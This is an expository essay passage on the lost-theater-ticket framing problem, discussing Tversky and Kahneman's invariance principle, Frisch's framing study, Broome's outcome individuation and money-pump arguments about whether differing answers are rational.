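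Fei and colleagues studied what people do after exceeding a limit, using field data they collected on 6.5 million grocery trips over twelve years. Shoppers who had overspent on one item cut back afterward, and they cut back more on items close to it in the hierarchy than on distant ones. This supports the idea that spending on one item restrains spending on nearby ones. But groceries, unlike theater tickets, can be stored, which allows another explanation. A family that has spent too much on steak may buy fewer pork ribs the following week simply because it still has steak in the freezer. Fei and colleagues distinguish closeness from substitution, since people also group goods that they use together, such as steak and steak sauce, or buy for the same occasion, such as cake mix and birthday candles. A cutback on steak sauce or candles would be harder to attribute to a full freezer, although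 a family that is eating less steak also needs less sauce.

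## Whether rational people must answer both questions alike

Someone who would buy a ticket after losing a $10 bill, but not after losing a $10 ticket, seems to contradict herself. That charge rests on four premises:

1. She has the same amount of money at the theater door in both versions.
2. She has the same options there, to buy a seat for $10 or to go home.
3. Only her money and the play matter to the choice.
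4. How she came to be $10 poorer makes no difference to the choice.

If all four are true, the two versions present the same choice, and she can't reasonably prefer to buy a ticket in one and go home in the other. The wording of the questions nearly guarantees the first two. A lost bill might still turn up, while the ticket is gone for good, but a small chance of recovering $10 shouldn't change whether she sees the play. The third and fourth are claims about what a sensible person cares about, and anyone who defends answering the two questions differently has to deny at least one of them.

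### What invariance requires

Tversky and Kahneman defined invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) as the principle that different representations of the same choice problem should lead to the same preference. They considered it the least disputed of the principles behind expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Some theorists had kept invariance but given up transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

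One of their examples concerns two treatments for lung cancer, surgery and radiation. Some people read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery, and others read that 10 of 100 die. Nobody dies during radiation treatment. The two descriptions of surgery are plainly equivalent, but 18% of the first group preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the second.

The two ticket questions describe different events, losing a ticket and losing a bill, that leave a person with the same money and the same options. Arithmetic cannot convert one event into the other, so calling them one problem takes a further judgment. Tversky and Kahneman's definition of invariance leaves that judgment to the person choosing. If she would regard the two descriptions as equivalent "upon reflection", it requires her to make the same choice in both, even if she never reflects. Whether the ticket answers violate invariance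 therefore depends on what people would think after comparing the versions.

Nobody in the original survey answered both versions, but the results put limits on the share of students who would buy a ticket only after losing cash. If the two groups of students were alike, the reasoning that gave a minimum of 13% for Li and Feldman's survey gives a minimum of 42% here. The maximum is the 54% who refused to replace a lost ticket, since anyone who would buy only after losing cash would also refuse. The maximum for Li and Feldman's survey is 23%, before allowing for sampling error.

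### Annoyance at paying twice

Kahneman and Tversky took a cautious view of the ticket answers in 1984, contrasting them with answers to a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When two programs were described by lives saved, 72% of respondents chose to save 200 people for certain rather than gamble on saving everyone, but only 22% chose the certain option when the same programs were described by deaths. Those descriptions differ only in form, but the two ticket versions may differ in substance, because paying twice for the same ticket may be more annoying than losing $10 in cash. Kahneman and Tversky called such feelings secondary consequences. If these count as legitimate reasons, the third premise is false and the two answers don't violate invariance.

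The theatergoer is annoyed at losing the ticket whether or not she buys another, so that annoyance gives her no reason to go home. She should instead compare the annoyance of paying twice with the annoyance of going home having spent $10 and seen nothing. Suppose she values the play at $15, so that another $10 ticket would normally leave her $5 better off. She should go home only if paying twice would bother her more than wasting the first $10, and she would pay more than $5 to avoid the difference. If she valued the play at $18, she would have to be willing to pay more than $8. Some people may well feel that strongly. The loss might also make the play worth less than $15 to her, if she would spend the first act thinking about her ticket.

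Kahneman and Tversky observed that framing can change how people experience an outcome as well as what they choose. A theatergoer who counts the lost ticket as part of the cost of the play feels that she is paying double, but she might not feel this way if she thought of the ticket as lost cash. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman had suggested that people facing a hard decision should ask "What will I feel then?" rather than "What do I want now?" If she stays away because she expects to be annoyed all evening, but would have forgotten the ticket once the curtain rose, she has mispredicted her feelings. Her answers to the two questions may still be consistent.

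Secondary consequences may also change when people think about them. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a shopper is pleased to save $5 on a $15 item until she realizes she wouldn't have made the same effort to save $10 on a $200 purchase. They recommended looking at a decision under several descriptions to work out how much such feelings should count. They did not recommend that people always make the same choice when the money and goods are the same.

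### What people think after seeing both versions

When Kahneman and Tversky gave both ticket questions to the same people, those who answered the lost-cash version first were significantly more willing to replace a lost ticket. Answering the lost-ticket version first had no effect on people's willingness to buy a ticket after losing cash. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that comparing the questions had helped people see that it makes sense to think of a lost ticket as lost cash, but not the reverse.

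A simple wish to appear consistent doesn't explain this result. People who had just refused to replace a ticket could have appeared consistent by also refusing to buy one after losing cash, and with 88% normally willing to buy, that share could have fallen a long way. It seems that some people who refuse to replace the ticket would regard the two versions as the same problem on reflection, and those people do violate invariance. Their number is unclear because Kahneman and Tversky published no percentages for this test. Others still answer differently with both versions in front of them, as at least a third did in Miccoli and Reips's within-subjects experiment.

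Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, asked people outright whether such differences were justified. Thirty-one psychology students answered nine pairs of problems on a computer, with other problems between the two versions of each pair. They then saw each pair together and decided whether one should treat the two situations alike. Frisch called an effect "true" if most people answered differently but thought they shouldn't, and "pseudo" if they stood by the difference. These are four of the pairs:

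| Pair | Answered differently | Thought the difference was right |
|---|---|---|
| Disease programs described by lives saved or by deaths | 65% | 10% |
| Driving to save $5 on a $125 jacket or on a $15 calculator | 52% | 43% |
| Playing tennis in pain with or without a paid club membership | 77% | 73% |
| Finishing a rich dessert that was bought or free | 39% | 23% |

The ticket problem was not among the nine, and the results vary too much to predict how students would have judged it. They gave very different verdicts even on the two pairs about sunk costs, the tennis and the dessert. The tennis pair is also flawed, because a club member can presumably play at no extra charge, while someone without a membership may have to pay for a court. This gives the member a good reason to play more often, whether or not sunk costs should matter. There were only 31 students, so the 43% for the jacket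 and calculator is about 13 people. Still, the study is good evidence that some people who treat two versions differently don't regard this as a mistake, which means they aren't violating invariance as Tversky and Kahneman define it.

### Which differences between outcomes may count

If people could decide entirely for themselves which differences matter, nobody could be inconsistent. John Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Mamou (2018) reconstructs his argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. In Broome's example, Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but he would rather go mountaineering than stay home. His preferences run in a circle, so they violate transitivity. Maurice replies that staying home looks cowardly when he could be in the mountains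 but not when he could be in Rome. He therefore counts staying home as two different outcomes, which removes the circle. Anyone with circular preferences could do the same by describing each outcome to include the alternative they turned down, so transitivity would not rule out any preferences.

A theatergoer can do the same by counting "going home after losing a ticket" and "going home after losing a bill" as different outcomes. But someone who would buy a ticket after losing a crumpled bill, and not after losing a crisp one, could do so too. A useful principle has to allow some of these distinctions and rule out others.

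Broome offered two ways to do this. The first is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to let people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between two outcomes when the difference gives no good reason for a preference. Either way, some preferences are irrational in themselves. Broome was arguing against moderate Humeans, whom he described in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Following David Hume, they think that no single preference can be irrational but that some combinations are. Broome argued that this position fails, because requirements on combinations rule out nothing unless something limits how people divide up outcomes.

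Under either of Broome's rules, annoyance can excuse different answers, but the condition of the bill can't. It is rational to prefer a pleasant evening to an unpleasant one, even if the annoyance that would spoil it is silly. Similarly, someone with an exaggerated fear of flying still has a reason to take the train, because she would suffer on the plane. A theatergoer who would feel no annoyance, and refuses to replace a lost ticket only because $20 seems too much for a play, has no such excuse, because her evening would be just as good after losing a ticket as after losing a bill.

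Mamou also discusses a milder test by James Dreier, who would accept Maurice's preferences if he really cares about how staying home compares with mountaineering, but not if he hadn't noticed the circle. One could test the theatergoer similarly by asking how much she would pay to have lost the bill instead of the ticket. If she would pay nothing, annoyance at paying twice can't be what stops her from buying. Mamou finds Dreier's test unreliable and also rejects Broome's conclusion. In Mamou's view, decision theory assumes that the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the person, so deciding what belongs in the description requires a separate theory. That seems right for the ticket problem, where the dispute is almost entirely about what to include.

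The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, in *Frame It Again*, goes further and defends some framing effects as rational. In his article *Against extensionality* (another name for invariance), he argues that the familiar textbook cases have made all framing effects look foolish. In one such case, people rate a basketball player more highly when they read the percentage of shots he made than when they read the percentage he missed. Bermúdez bases his defense on different cases. In one, a person who has decided to fast until lunch is tempted by breakfast. She may prefer skipping breakfast to eating it if she thinks of skipping it as being resolute, although the act is the same. In another, Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's tragedy, must sacrifice his daughter to get a wind for his fleet. He prefers following the goddess's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them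 to murdering his daughter, while knowing that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

These cases involve a person's values and emotions far more than a percentage of missed shots does. The survey respondents were more like the basketball raters, because they read one version in a classroom questionnaire and had no reason to think of another. Bermúdez's defense would fit a theatergoer who knows she could treat the lost ticket as lost cash but chooses not to, perhaps because she is trying to spend less.

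### Charging a fee for each change of mind

Philosophers and economists often argue against circular preferences by showing that a trader could exploit a person who holds them. In this "money pump", as Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1986, the person pays for a series of exchanges that brings her back to where she started.

A trader at the theater door might try to exploit the woman who values the play at $15 and has lost her ticket. He persuades her to think of the lost ticket as lost cash, and she buys another from him for $10. Then he tells her that the play has cost her $20. She regrets the purchase and sells the ticket back to him for $9. He points out that her first $10 is gone whatever she does, so she buys the ticket again for $10. Each time she sells it back, she has lost another $1 and has no ticket.

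The scheme works only if each description changes the theatergoer's preference enough that she will pay the fee, and if she changes her mind whenever the trader prompts her. She must also fail to add up her losses or foresee the next step. According to *Money Pump with Foresight*, a person with circular preferences can stop the standard money pump by thinking ahead, but not a second kind in which the trader persists. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes another that works under weaker assumptions about how well the person reasons. These pumps target someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time. The theatergoer has one preference at a time and keeps changing it, so she can refuse the first trade if she expects to regret the purchase.

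She can also block the scheme by settling on one description of a lost ticket. She buys a seat once and keeps it if she always treats the lost ticket as lost cash, and never buys if she always treats it as part of the cost of the play. Under the second policy, she can still buy a ticket after losing a bill, so she can give both of the answers that looked inconsistent without paying the trader anything. The trader profits when she describes the same loss in two ways, but the survey questions are about two different losses.

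A steady policy might still cost her money once. Suppose the theater offered, for $1, to refund her lost ticket and then fine her $10 for carelessness. The refund would clear her mental account for the play, she would charge the fine to a different account, and she might then buy a new ticket. She would have paid $21 for an evening she could have had for $20. This comes close to the standard in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, by which an otherwise rational person must end up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she faced. But in that work, an outcome includes everything the person cares about. If the refund spares her the feeling of paying twice, she got something for her dollar. The exploitation argument therefore can't show that the feeling shouldn't count.

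### Does a budget justify refusing?

A theatergoer who refuses to replace a lost ticket might argue that she is following a useful rule. Tversky and Kahneman noted in 1981 that people often frame their choices deliberately to control themselves, and cited work by Thaler and the economist Hersh Shefrin, among others. They compared this self-control to that of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to follow the Sirens. A limit on her theater spending might likewise protect her from choices she would later regret.

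It is harder to see why a lost ticket should count toward the limit when a lost bill doesn't. If the purpose is to stop her from going out too often, neither loss should count, because she hasn't yet had an evening out. If the purpose is to keep enough money for rent, both should count, because each leaves her $10 poorer. Both should also count if the purpose is to punish carelessness.

The best case for the distinction is that a simple rule is easier to follow. A person who counts every ticket she pays for has little to argue with herself about. If she makes an exception for a lost ticket, she may soon make one for a play she left at the interval. A strict rule also does little harm if she rarely loses tickets. If refusing means giving up enjoyment worth a net $5 once in ten years, that averages 50 cents a year, and a rule that prevents even one foolish purchase a year is probably worth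 more. It could then be rational to have the rule even though it gives the wrong result on this evening.

A similar defense is that people have limited attention. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that acting on the first description that comes to mind can be reasonable when looking for others takes effort. But the effort is small at the theater door, since people in the order experiment became more willing to replace a ticket after simply answering the lost-cash version first. That result also counts against the self-control defense, at least for the people who changed their minds, because someone with a rule she valued would have no reason to drop it after reading about a lost bill.

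### Which answer to give up

If a person accepts all four premises but would buy a ticket after one loss and go home after the other, her preferences are inconsistent. She can make them consistent by buying both times or going home both times. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in 1981 that the requirement that preferences be coherent "offers no guidance" on which preference to drop.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that when people compare two descriptions of a problem, one might prove better. In the disease problem it isn't obvious which preference to abandon, but they said that one description has a clear advantage in some other problems, "perhaps" including the ticket problem. The order effect they reported three years later supports this, since people moved toward replacing the ticket. For someone who values the play at $15 and wouldn't mind paying twice, buying is plainly the better choice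 because the play is worth more to her than the $10 ticket. Coherence doesn't require her to buy, though. She would be just as coherent if she went home after either loss, even though she would miss an evening worth $15 to her to save $10.
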